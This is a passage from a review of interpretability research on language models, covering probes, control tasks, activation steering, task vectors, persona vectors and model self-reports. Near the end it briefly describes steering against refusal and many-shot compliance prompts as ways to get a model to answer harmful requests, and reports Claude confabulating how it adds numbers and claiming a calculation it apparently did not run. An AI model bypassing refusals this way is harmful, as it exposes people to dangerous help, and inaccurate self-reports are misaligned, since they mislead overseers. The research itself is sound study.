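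The reading error of 0.07 is too low, because Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored the probe on the same prompts. With 4,096 weights and 8,000 prompts, even fitting pure noise would give an error of about 0.5. But they found the same pattern in a small transformer that they could test on every possible input of up to eight symbols, so overfitting isn't the whole explanation. They also chose the size of the penalty by how well the intervention worked. Penalised probes are a sensible default, but only an intervention can show whether a particular probe has found something the model uses.

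Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe whose direction does affect behaviour. The probe predicts from Gemma 2 9B's hidden states whether a statement is true. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features, then removed groups of features while the model, under instructions to deceive, labelled statements true or false. Removing 16 features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to changed 13% of answers. Removing features that only the probe was sensitive to changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The shared features could be expected to have more effect, since the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5% when they selected the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other.

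Sometimes the information a probe decodes seems to have almost no effect on what the model writes. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a small classifier could predict fairly well which animal some models were going to name. But when the researchers copied in hidden states from a prompt that led to a different animal, the model named that animal less than 10% of the time.

### Control tasks

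Hewitt and Liang (2019) presented a way to measure the retina problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label words with their part of speech, such as noun or verb, using hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be in category 12 and "ran" in category 31. These labels follow no rule, so a probe can only succeed by memorising the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang called the difference in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity.

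| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at predicting parts of speech, but the large neural network is also very good at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe both to predict parts of speech and to memorise.

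That explanation exposes a weakness in control tasks. A hidden state that identifies the word already contains what is needed to look up its random label, so success on the control task isn't due only to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a new kind of probe that got 74.5% on the random labels. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the study, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

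A control works best when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and success. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

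### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond. It had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so some were likely to seem responsive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on language models has similar problems, and demonstrates one using BERT with random weights. This network has learned nothing, yet some of its activity correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative, and a probe could tell the two apart better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations but doesn't explain the probe's success. Even random weights give different words different hidden states, so a probe can learn that words like "awful" appear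 in negative reviews, using only information that was already in the input.

The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many random versions of the network. If k of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. On the film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, but a probe can't show that training put it there, because much of it is available from the words alone.

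Random networks and shuffled labels are controls for different things. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the inputs and the property, so a probe that still does well must be overfitting. Using a random network keeps that link but removes what the trained layers contribute. Researchers can also randomise only part of a network. In a test on Pythia-160m, a small open model, researchers kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer) and randomised all the layers above them. They then trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names.

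A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location (an R² of 0.45). After the random layers, it explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings and, by the end of the network, clearly better than the random layers. So the trained layers add some geographic structure, but most of the information the probe uses is already in the embeddings. The embeddings acquire this information in training, presumably because names of nearby places tend to occur in similar texts.

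### A world map in all 17 models

In the clearest positive result from the audit by Wu and colleagues, linear probes predicted the coordinates of held-out cities in every model, with an R² between 0.43 and 0.68. The researchers tested models from five families (Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma) with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They trained the probes on the hidden state of the last token in prompts such as "The city of Tokyo", using 45 cities. When they shuffled the coordinates, R² fell to about zero.

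Wu and colleagues consider the map the only one of their four results that is consistent across all the models. They attribute this to their simple method, which involves no intervention and no selection of individual units. But they compared the probes only with shuffled coordinates, not with random layers or the embeddings. The Pythia result suggests that embeddings alone could account for much of the score, although the two studies used different places and prompts, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The audit shows that geography is readable in all 17 models, but other experiments would be needed to determine whether the models' layers build the map and whether the models use it to answer questions.

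### Tuning curves and number units

A tuning curve shows how strongly a neuron or unit responds as one property of the stimulus changes. Some neurons in animals have bell-shaped curves for number. One might respond most to five objects, less to four or six, and hardly at all to one or ten. Other tuning curves are monotonic, so the response only rises or only falls as the number grows. Bell-shaped curves suggest that the number is encoded by which units are most active, while monotonic curves suggest that it is encoded by how active the units are.

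To see which kind language models have, Wu and colleagues recorded units while each model read "The number is 1", "The number is 2" and so on up to 40. Every model had units that tracked the number closely. The best unit's activity correlated with the number at 0.68 to 0.98 on held-out examples.

When the researchers ranked the units by this correlation, all the top ones were monotonic, but this is weak evidence about the models because the ranking favours monotonic units. A unit with a symmetrical bell-shaped tuning curve centred on 20.5, the middle of the range, has a correlation of exactly 0 with the number because the curve's rise and fall cancel out. It could therefore rank last even if it responded perfectly reliably to number.

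They then ranked units by how well a quadratic curve, which can fit both a steady rise and a single peak, predicted each unit's responses to held-out numbers. With this rule, they found bell-shaped units in every model, although not always among the top 30. Bell-shaped units made up 13–43% of the top 30 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models and 0–10% in the Qwen models, with none in five of the seven Qwen models. These percentages depend on the researchers' threshold for calling a curve bell-shaped.

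A unit might also respond to the tokens "17" and "18" rather than to the size of the numbers. To check, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the numbers written as words. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the bell-shaped units' curves for digits and words had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random units. The bell-shaped units therefore carry some information about magnitude regardless of format, but random units show part of this agreement too. For most Qwen models, the correlation was below 0.55.

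The paper also derives what an ideal code would look like if a model represented number by a single quantity φ(n). Assume that this quantity has a fixed amount of noise and that training rewards the model for telling numbers apart in proportion to how common they are. The model should then space common numbers further apart, so that the slope of φ at each number is proportional to the number's frequency. If the number n appears with a frequency proportional to 1/n, then

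φ(n) ∝ log n.

On this scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 1 and 2, which resembles how people compare quantities. This code is monotonic, but it is compatible with the bell-shaped units because a group of them can together represent a steadily rising quantity. The derivation describes an optimum under these assumptions, and the experiment doesn't show that the models reach it.

### Steering and its strength

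Steering adds a direction to the hidden states while the model runs. To steer towards Paris, Wu and colleagues averaged a model's hidden states over sentences about Paris, some of which described the city without naming it. They subtracted the average over neutral sentences and scaled the difference to a length of 1. If h is a hidden state, |h| is its length and d is this direction, the steered hidden state is

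h′ = h + c·|h|·d,

where c is the strength of the intervention as a fraction of the hidden state's length. For a hidden state of length 100, a strength of c = 0.2 adds a change of length 20.

As with electrical stimulation, the effect of adding a direction depends on its strength. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was writing a short story about a woman looking out of a window over her morning coffee. With c = 0.2 in the Paris direction, the garden outside became a Parisian street with the Eiffel Tower in view. With c = 0.35, the model only repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France".

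Many researchers instead add the direction with a fixed, unscaled coefficient. Hidden states differ in length between models, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that they also grow longer from layer to layer. A change of length 20 is 20% of the length of a hidden state of length 100, but 5% of one of length 400. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the same formula as Wu and colleagues because a fixed coefficient could be negligible in one model and overwhelming in another.

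Scaling by length doesn't guarantee an equal dose either. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) takes a model that accepts images and steers it along the difference between its hidden states for frightening and neutral scenes. Hidden states in the relevant layers had average lengths of about 244 to 391, but this difference had a length of only 33 to 59. A strength of c = 1 would therefore have been about seven times the natural difference. The researchers instead used the natural difference as their unit, which ties the dose to a change that occurs in the data.

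### Does steering work better in larger models?

Wu and colleagues first steered five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using unscaled directions, a fixed coefficient and a fixed layer. They measured how much the probability of the target's first token increased, and found that the effect grew steadily with model size. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) had reported the opposite trend in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, where steering became less effective from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues argue that unscaled coefficients can produce either trend. In their five models, the length of the unscaled direction was between 12% and 27% of the hidden state's length, with no clear relationship to model size.

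They then changed the experiment in three ways:

- They scaled the intervention with the formula above.
- They measured a contrast instead of a single probability. Steering towards Paris had to make words such as "Eiffel" more likely relative to words about Tokyo, steering towards Tokyo had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither.
- They chose the layer and strength for each model on some of the concepts and measured the effect on others. They used 24 concepts in total, including cities, people, animals and abstract ideas.

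The choice of layer made a visible difference. At a fixed layer two-thirds of the way through the network, the share of concepts that passed all the tests jumped between 25% and 88% from one model to the next. When the researchers chose the layer on held-out concepts, every model did best about 80% of the way through, and the share was 71–100%. (They had also increased the number of concepts from eight to 24, so the layer may not explain all of the improvement.) The average effect was clearly above zero in all five models:

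| Qwen3 model | Average steering effect | Concepts passing all tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 9.4 | 71% |
| 1.7B | 17.2 | 100% |
| 4B | 6.9 | 79% |
| 8B | 13.2 | 79% |
| 14B | 13.1 | 75% |

The effect rose by an average of 0.31 for each doubling in size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. It no longer grew steadily, but the interval is still consistent with a moderate increase. Wu and colleagues say they would need three to four times as many concepts or models to rule out a slope of about 0.3.

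Even that interval is probably too narrow. It comes from resampling only the concepts, but the five models are separate training runs and may differ in more than size. A regression on the five averages in the table gives nearly the same slope, but with an interval of about −3.7 to 4.3. Five models that vary this much can't settle the question.

It is also unclear which correction removed the original trend. Wu and colleagues conclude that any one of them is enough. They compared scaled with unscaled interventions and fixed with chosen settings, and found no significant trend in any of the four combinations. But all four used the improved measure, so the comparison shows that changing the measure was enough, not that scaling the intervention or choosing the layer would have been enough alone. The unscaled, fixed version had a slope of 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62, which only just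 includes zero.

Steering also had a significant effect in all five of the largest models, which have 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran these models with less precise weights to save memory and tried fewer layers and strengths, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable with those in the table. The lower precision probably made little difference, since Qwen3-32B had an effect of 4.9 at normal precision and 4.3 at 8-bit precision.

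The steering strengths may also have been too high. For the largest models, the researchers tried c = 0.5, 1 and 2, all above the 0.35 at which Llama 3.1 8B could only repeat "Paris". The usable range varies with the model and the concept, but a model that produces gibberish about Paris could still pass a test that compares words about Paris with words about Tokyo. Many of the sentences used to find the direction named the city, so steering might promote the word "Paris" more than the idea of the city. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving the names out of these sentences in future work.

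Forcing the single unit most selective for a concept to a high value damaged the output without making the model write about the concept. In one model, the responses of such units to the concept and to other text differed by about six standard deviations on the examples used to choose the units. On new examples the difference was about two, and some units did no better than units chosen for a made-up concept.

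### Units for Chinese and English

In the audit's fourth experiment, Wu and colleagues looked for units that serve one language. They selected units using 32 sentences in each language, set them to zero, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting 12 other sentences in each language. Removing units specific to Chinese should harm prediction more in Chinese than in English, and removing units specific to English should do the reverse.

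They ranked the units by estimated causal importance, which they calculated by multiplying each unit's activation by its gradient. Hanna and colleagues used a similar shortcut to find circuits. Removing the Chinese units harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English units harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five, so just those five showed a full double dissociation.

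The researchers then ranked units in nine of the models by how much more active they were in one language than in the other. This time, the Chinese and English units each passed in seven of the nine models. The earlier asymmetry had therefore disappeared, although Wu and colleagues describe it as reversed. A researcher who had used only one of the rankings could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how these models organise languages.

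A factorial analysis gives a clearer result. If losing important units of any kind harms Chinese more than English, this would raise the selectivity of the Chinese units and lower that of the English units by the same amount, so adding the two cancels the effect. In Llama 3.1 70B, the Chinese units had a selectivity of 8.8 and the English units −4.2, meaning that removing the English units harmed Chinese more. The sum was still positive, at 4.6, and it was significantly positive in all 17 models. Each lesion was therefore relatively more harmful to its own language, although 12 test sentences are few and setting units to zero can do damage unrelated to language.

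The audit is a preprint, and no other group has yet reported replicating it. Its comparisons between model families are hard to interpret because the Qwen models and Phi-4 are base models and the rest are instruction-tuned. But being a base model can't fully explain why Qwen had so few bell-shaped number units, because 27% of Phi-4's top units were bell-shaped.

### Which controls should a reader look for?

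The right control depends on what the researchers claim:

| Claim | Controls to look for |
| --- | --- |
| The hidden states contain a property | Tests on held-out items, with shuffled labels or a control task |
| The model's layers work the property out | The same probe on the embeddings and on networks with random layers |
| The model uses the property | An intervention, compared with other changes of the same size |
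| Units have a certain tuning curve | A selection rule that doesn't favour one shape, and new stimuli |
| Different units serve different tasks | Both lesions tested on both tasks, with more than one way of ranking units |
| An effect grows with model size | Comparable doses, settings chosen on separate data, and enough models to show how much they vary |

An intervention should be compared with another change of the same size. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes replacing a hidden state during a model's written reasoning with one from a point where the model was about to mention a different answer. This often changed which answer the model mentioned next, while another change of the same size almost never did. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. The hidden state affected the next mention, but there was no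 sign that it affected the decision. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory. A study that measured only the next mention could have wrongly concluded that the hidden state affected the decision.

Steering studies should also fix the layer and strength before the final test. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does this, and reports the strength both as a raw coefficient and relative to the typical length of a hidden state. It then tests the model's other capabilities at the chosen setting, which can show whether a strong steering effect comes with general damage to the model.

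Few of these checks take much compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and none of them needs training.

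## How does a prompt change what happens inside the model?

A prompt changes a model's hidden states through the model's ordinary computation, because each hidden state depends on the tokens up to that point. The prompt doesn't change the weights. Steering also changes hidden states, but from outside that computation. Researchers can therefore treat prompts and steering as two ways of changing the same hidden states, and ask whether one can have effects that the other can't.

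### From the examples to the answer

Consider a prompt with three solved examples and one unsolved one:

France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Kenya → Nairobi, Peru →

Given the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a capable model will continue with "Lima" without being told to name capitals. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model keeps nothing it "learns" once the prompt is gone.

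The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last arrow, so the relevant information has to get there. Attention carries it. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, write out the steps in a simplified form, with a single attention head. Each layer multiplies the hidden state of token i by fixed tables of weights to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The share of its attention that token i gives to token j is

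Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

where d is the number of values in a query and the sum runs over token i and all the tokens before it. The layer then adds Σ Aᵢⱼvⱼ to the token's hidden state.

Suppose qᵢ·kⱼ/√d is 2 between the last arrow and "Peru" and 0 between the arrow and each of two other tokens. The arrow gives about 0.79 of its attention to "Peru" and 0.11 to each of the others. A different prompt would produce different queries and keys from the same weights, so information would move between different positions. This is how a network with fixed weights can do different tasks after different prompts.

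At the first arrow, the model has only "France" to work from, because each token receives information only from earlier tokens. "French" or "Europe" would be as reasonable a continuation as "Paris". By the last arrow, the prompt has given three complete pairs, each matching a country with its capital. The hidden state there has to reflect both the current country and the task of naming its capital. In 2023, two groups of researchers found that they could move the information about the task separately from the country.

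### Moving a task into another prompt

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that a model compresses the examples into a single list of numbers, a task vector, which then determines how it handles the query. Activation patching can test this. A researcher saves the hidden state at the last arrow of a prompt with examples, gives the model "Peru →" without examples, and replaces the hidden state at that arrow with the saved one. The first prompt has to end with a different country, such as "Chile →", because otherwise the saved state might contain the answer instead of the task. If the model now writes "Lima", the vector has replaced the three examples. Hendel and colleagues found that in-context learning often worked this way across a range of models and tasks.

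*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) describes a more thorough version of the procedure. In one task, the model had to copy the first term of an expression, so the correct answer to "7 @ 4 =" was "7". The researchers used 100 prompts with 60 examples each to obtain a vector at the equals sign, then inserted it into 100 new queries that had no examples. They repeated this at different layers and used the accuracy to choose a layer. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) sets a standard for success: accuracy with the vector must be close to accuracy with the full examples and higher than accuracy without the vector or examples. If a model scores 90% with examples and 20% without, a vector that gives 85% meets the standard, but one that gives 30% is too far below 90%.

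The other 2023 study, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, concluded that such vectors act as references to functions, such as "give the capital of". A vector that only made the names of capitals more likely would raise "Paris" and "Tokyo" along with "Lima". The study found that part of the effect may work like a shift in word meaning, but that this couldn't explain everything the vectors did. Adding a vector in the late layers had almost no effect, and this drop in effect was sharpest in the largest models. This makes sense if the vector only specifies the task and later layers still have to find the answer.

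Later work confirmed that the technique is useful but complicated the explanation. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites evidence that task vectors appear even in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data, and also work in models that handle images. It proposes that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, but acknowledges that the mechanism is poorly understood. It also cites a finding that combining hidden states from several layers and arrows gives better results, which suggests that the last arrow in a single layer doesn't always hold everything the model has extracted from the examples.

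A successful transplant also shows only that the vector can replace the examples. When the examples are present, later layers can attend to them directly, so the model may not rely on the vector alone. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* reports that models can also perform several in-context tasks at once, "in superposition". That result is easier to explain if a prompt changes the probabilities of different tasks rather than switching one of them on.

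### Examples as evidence

One influential account treats in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference. During training, a model learns about many kinds of text, such as lists of capitals or conversations with a rude person. The prompt provides evidence about which kind it is in. If x is the prompt, y the continuation and c a kind of text (a "latent concept"), then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x), with p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c),

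where the sum runs over all the concepts. The model's "belief" in a concept is p(c | x), which is just a probability and implies nothing about conscious belief.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, extended this account to steering. They considered only two possibilities, a target concept such as a narcissistic persona and everything else. If o is the odds of the target, their formula is

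log o = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m.

Here b is the log odds before any examples or steering, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and m is the steering strength. The constant γ sets how much the examples matter, and the constant a sets how much the steering matters. The probability of an answer that fits the target is 1/(1 + 1/o).

If every example were an independent piece of evidence of the same strength, the second term would be γN. But earlier studies had found that each additional example counts for less, so Bigelow and colleagues added the exponent and fitted α to the data. The steering term represents a change to the prior, in Bayesian terms. It assumes that the log odds of a concept depend linearly on the hidden state's position along some direction, so moving a distance m along that direction adds the same amount to the log odds regardless of the prompt.

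Take b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 as invented values:

| Examples in the prompt | Probability without steering | Probability with a·m = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The probability changes slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The number of examples at which it reaches one half is

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)),

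which is 16 without steering and 4 with it. In this example, the steering replaces 12 examples.

### How well does the formula predict behaviour?

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. For each persona, they had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a certain statement. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the other half, which controlled for a general bias towards "Yes". The examples were up to 128 earlier exchanges in the chat in which the assistant had answered as the persona would. The researchers read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly.

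The formula predicts that the probability follows an S-shaped curve as N^(1−α) grows, that it follows another as the steering strength grows, and that the effects of examples and steering add up in the log odds. All three predictions held within the range of steering strengths that the researchers analysed. On held-out data, predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, and predicted and observed values of N* had a correlation of 0.97. The pattern was similar for a task in which the examples swapped the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

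These correlations are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The formula has four fitted constants, and the held-out data differed from the rest only in steering strength, so the researchers did not have to predict how the model would respond to a new persona. Many S-shaped curves would also fit this kind of data well. The third prediction is more informative, because steering could easily have changed how effective the examples were instead of adding to their effect.

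Bigelow and colleagues also point out limits to the account. The relationship no longer holds when steering is too strong, and steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini. It usually worked in only one or a few layers. The formula fits averages over many answers better than individual ones. Steering vectors calculated from prompts with several examples were weaker than those calculated from a single question, even after the researchers scaled both kinds to the same length. They had expected otherwise and have no explanation yet.

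*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that the range of effective strengths varied considerably with the concept and the prompt. This may be consistent with the formula, because a shift of 2 in the log odds changes the most likely answer for a prompt that starts at −1 but not for one that starts at −4.

Even a perfect fit would only describe the model's behaviour. It would support the claim that prompts and steering affect the same choice, but it would not show how the model combines them.

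### Reading a persona from a system prompt

A system prompt usually describes a persona instead of demonstrating it, for example by telling a chatbot to be supportive. If the description changes the hidden states consistently, researchers might be able to read the persona from them before the chatbot replies. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built an interface that tries to do this for people who design their own chatbots.

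They used a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and eight traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. For each trait, another model wrote five pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite, along with 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job. Llama's answers to every combination made 400 responses per trait. A third model checked that the responses showed what the system prompt had asked for. The persona vector b is the difference between the average hidden states of the remaining responses on the two sides. If a is the hidden state of the last token of a new system prompt, its persona score is

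s = a·b / |b|,

which measures how far that hidden state lies in the direction of the trait.

To check the scores, they had a model write 25 system prompts for each trait, requesting the trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 73–90% of the variance in the scores for five of the traits, including empathy and toxicity, but 56–57% for sycophancy and encouragement and only 34% for hallucination. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the layer that gave the best average result on these same prompts. The figures also compare the scores with the level requested, which the chatbot's behavior may not match. This matters most for hallucination, since a chatbot can invent facts without being told to.

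Shorter prompts also gave more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so a designer could change the score by adding a sentence that doesn't affect the persona.

Because of how attention works, later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the hidden state at the end of the system prompt stays the same however the conversation goes. This is why the interface can calculate a score in advance, but also why the score can't reflect anything that happens later, such as a user gradually talking the chatbot into flattery.

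In one study, 80 people each wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted the chatbot's traits. Their predictions differed significantly from the persona scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse (they counted each trait and its opposite separately). Karny and colleagues take this to mean that people misjudge their chatbots. But the study compared the predictions only with the persona scores, some of which may be wrong. Ratings of the actual conversations would show whether the predictions or the scores were more accurate. Seeing the scores did not lead people to revise their prompts more often, but it did increase their trust in the chatbot, which is a benefit only if the scores are accurate.

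### Can steering do what prompts can't?

The largest test of steering discussed here covered 512 concepts. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues released it as a preprint, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, in 2025, and *Science* published it in February 2026. The concepts fell into five classes: fears, moods, places a person might love, fields of expertise, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. For each concept, an algorithm learned to distinguish hidden states with the concept from those without it, which produced a direction the researchers used to steer the model. Finding a direction took less than a minute on one graphics processor, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. The researchers used open models because they couldn't test closed ones such as Claude.

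In MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, Radhakrishnan claims that not all the concepts in a model are "actively exposed", and that the method can activate them in ways that prompting can't.

Steering reaches new states in the strict sense that most steered states will not match any state that a prompt produces. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so they can produce only finitely many hidden states, whereas a researcher can vary the strength of steering almost continuously. The more interesting claim is that steering leads to behaviour that no prompt could produce.

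Most of the 512 concepts can't support that claim, because of how the researchers found the directions. Davarmanesh and colleagues report that half of the training prompts began with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." The direction for that fear came from the difference the instruction made to the model's hidden states. If it had made no difference, there would have been no direction to learn. So a prompt could already evoke these concepts, and steering reproduced the effect without the instruction.

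Refusal is a better candidate for behaviour that steering can change and prompting cannot. A model normally refuses a direct request for instructions on robbing a bank, but the researchers got it to answer by steering against refusal. Davarmanesh and colleagues make the more careful claim that steering can produce behaviour that prompting "readily cannot". Prompts can overcome refusals, but such prompts are hard to engineer. Some consist of a long series of examples in which the assistant complies, and the formula from Bigelow and colleagues predicts that enough examples can have the same effect as steering.

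The researchers also found that steering improved translation from Python to C++, and the preprint reports gains beyond standard prompting, so steering can beat the prompts they tried. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types* (2024) reports a similar result for models that had to fill in the type of a variable in a program. Adding a direction significantly improved accuracy, and a direction found in TypeScript worked in Python. In-context examples had a negligible effect on the problems the model got wrong on its own. This is probably the best evidence here for the claim, because the researchers tried a reasonable kind of prompt and it failed, although they tested only one kind of prompt on one narrow task.

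For everyday purposes, prompting often works better than steering. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compared a commercial steering tool with plain instructions on ten goals and two Llama models. Instructions were about the best method overall. Steering alone produced less of the intended behaviour and less coherent text, although the only judge was another language model. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* found that steering was least successful for surface features such as emoji and punctuation, which are easy to ask for in a prompt.

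Zwirner, Hu and colleagues found that combining a prompt with steering controlled the language of a model's output more reliably than either alone, without harming its performance on the task. We would expect this result if prompting and steering both add to the same log odds, but it is also consistent with other explanations.

Any such comparison also depends on how good the steering method is. Davarmanesh and colleagues, who include one of the leaders of the *Science* study, repeated the 512-concept test on Llama 3.1 8B. The directions come from hidden states at a token near the end of the chat template, and the choice of token made an enormous difference:

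| Token used to find the direction | Fears steered | Moods steered | Average over all five classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marker that opens the assistant's header | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| Marker that closes it (the earlier choice) | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Whichever token attends most to the instruction, chosen for each layer | 72.7% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

The third method uses attention to measure how much the instruction affected each token. The researchers then used the same measure to label the training prompts. An instruction to act like someone afraid of snakes should matter a lot before "What is your greatest fear?" and very little before "What color is the sky?", but the earlier method had labelled both prompts with the same level of fear. The new labels, together with the better choice of token, brought the success rate to about 95%.

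Someone who had tested only the earlier method might have concluded that the model had no usable direction for most fears. A limited search for prompts could similarly miss ones that work. A fair test would search for prompts as thoroughly as for directions, perhaps with the algorithms that construct prompts to activate a single unit, and would compare the resulting hidden states as well as the completions.

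## Can a model be asked how it works?

A researcher could ask a model how it reached an answer instead of searching for prompts and directions. Models usually reply with a fluent explanation, but the explanation is another completion and may not describe how the model reached its answer. Hu and Levy's work on grammar showed that a model's answers about sentences can disagree with the probabilities it gives those sentences. Explanations of a model's own workings are harder to check because the researcher needs a separate measurement of what happened inside the network.

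### How Claude added two numbers

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic had both a model's own explanation of how it adds two numbers and a measurement of how it does so. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, and found that it adds along parallel paths. One path approximates the answer, while another works out the last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, the first path might narrow the answer to between 88 and 97, and the second would find that it ends in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. The only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

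When the researchers asked the model to explain its method, it described the one children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method gives the same answer, so nobody could have spotted the mismatch from the text alone. The mismatch probably arose because the training data contains many explanations of carrying and few, if any, of the parallel paths. The model could have learned to add from one kind of example and to explain addition from another.

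Psychologists call an invented but sincere explanation a confabulation, and people produce them too. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, cite experiments on choice blindness. In these experiments, people choose an option and the experimenter swaps it for another. They often fail to notice, and then give reasons for choosing an option they didn't choose. Dehaene and Naccache add that people can introspect fairly well on slow, step-by-step thinking, but not on most of what the brain does.

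The traced account also has limits. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, explains that the researchers trained a second network to rewrite Claude's activity as more interpretable features, then followed the connections between those features. This only approximates the original model and doesn't capture how attention shifts between tokens. The limitation matters more in another case Kahn describes, in which the model claimed to have run a calculation and the researchers found no evidence of one, because a method that misses part of the network can easily miss a calculation that took place. The evidence of a mismatch is stronger for the sums, where the researchers found the model using a different method from the one it described.

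### Adding a concept and asking about it

To find out whether any self-reports depend on the state they describe, a researcher can create a known state and ask about it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with nine Claude models, using a form of steering called concept injection:

1. Record the hidden state just before the model replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average hidden state for 100 other words. The difference, v, represents "bread".
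2. Start a conversation that has nothing to do with bread. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the network and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
4. From just before this question until the end of the reply, add s·v to the hidden state at one layer, where s is the strength of the injection.

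Lindsey repeated this with 50 words, many layers and four strengths. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. There were no false alarms in 100 control trials without an injection.

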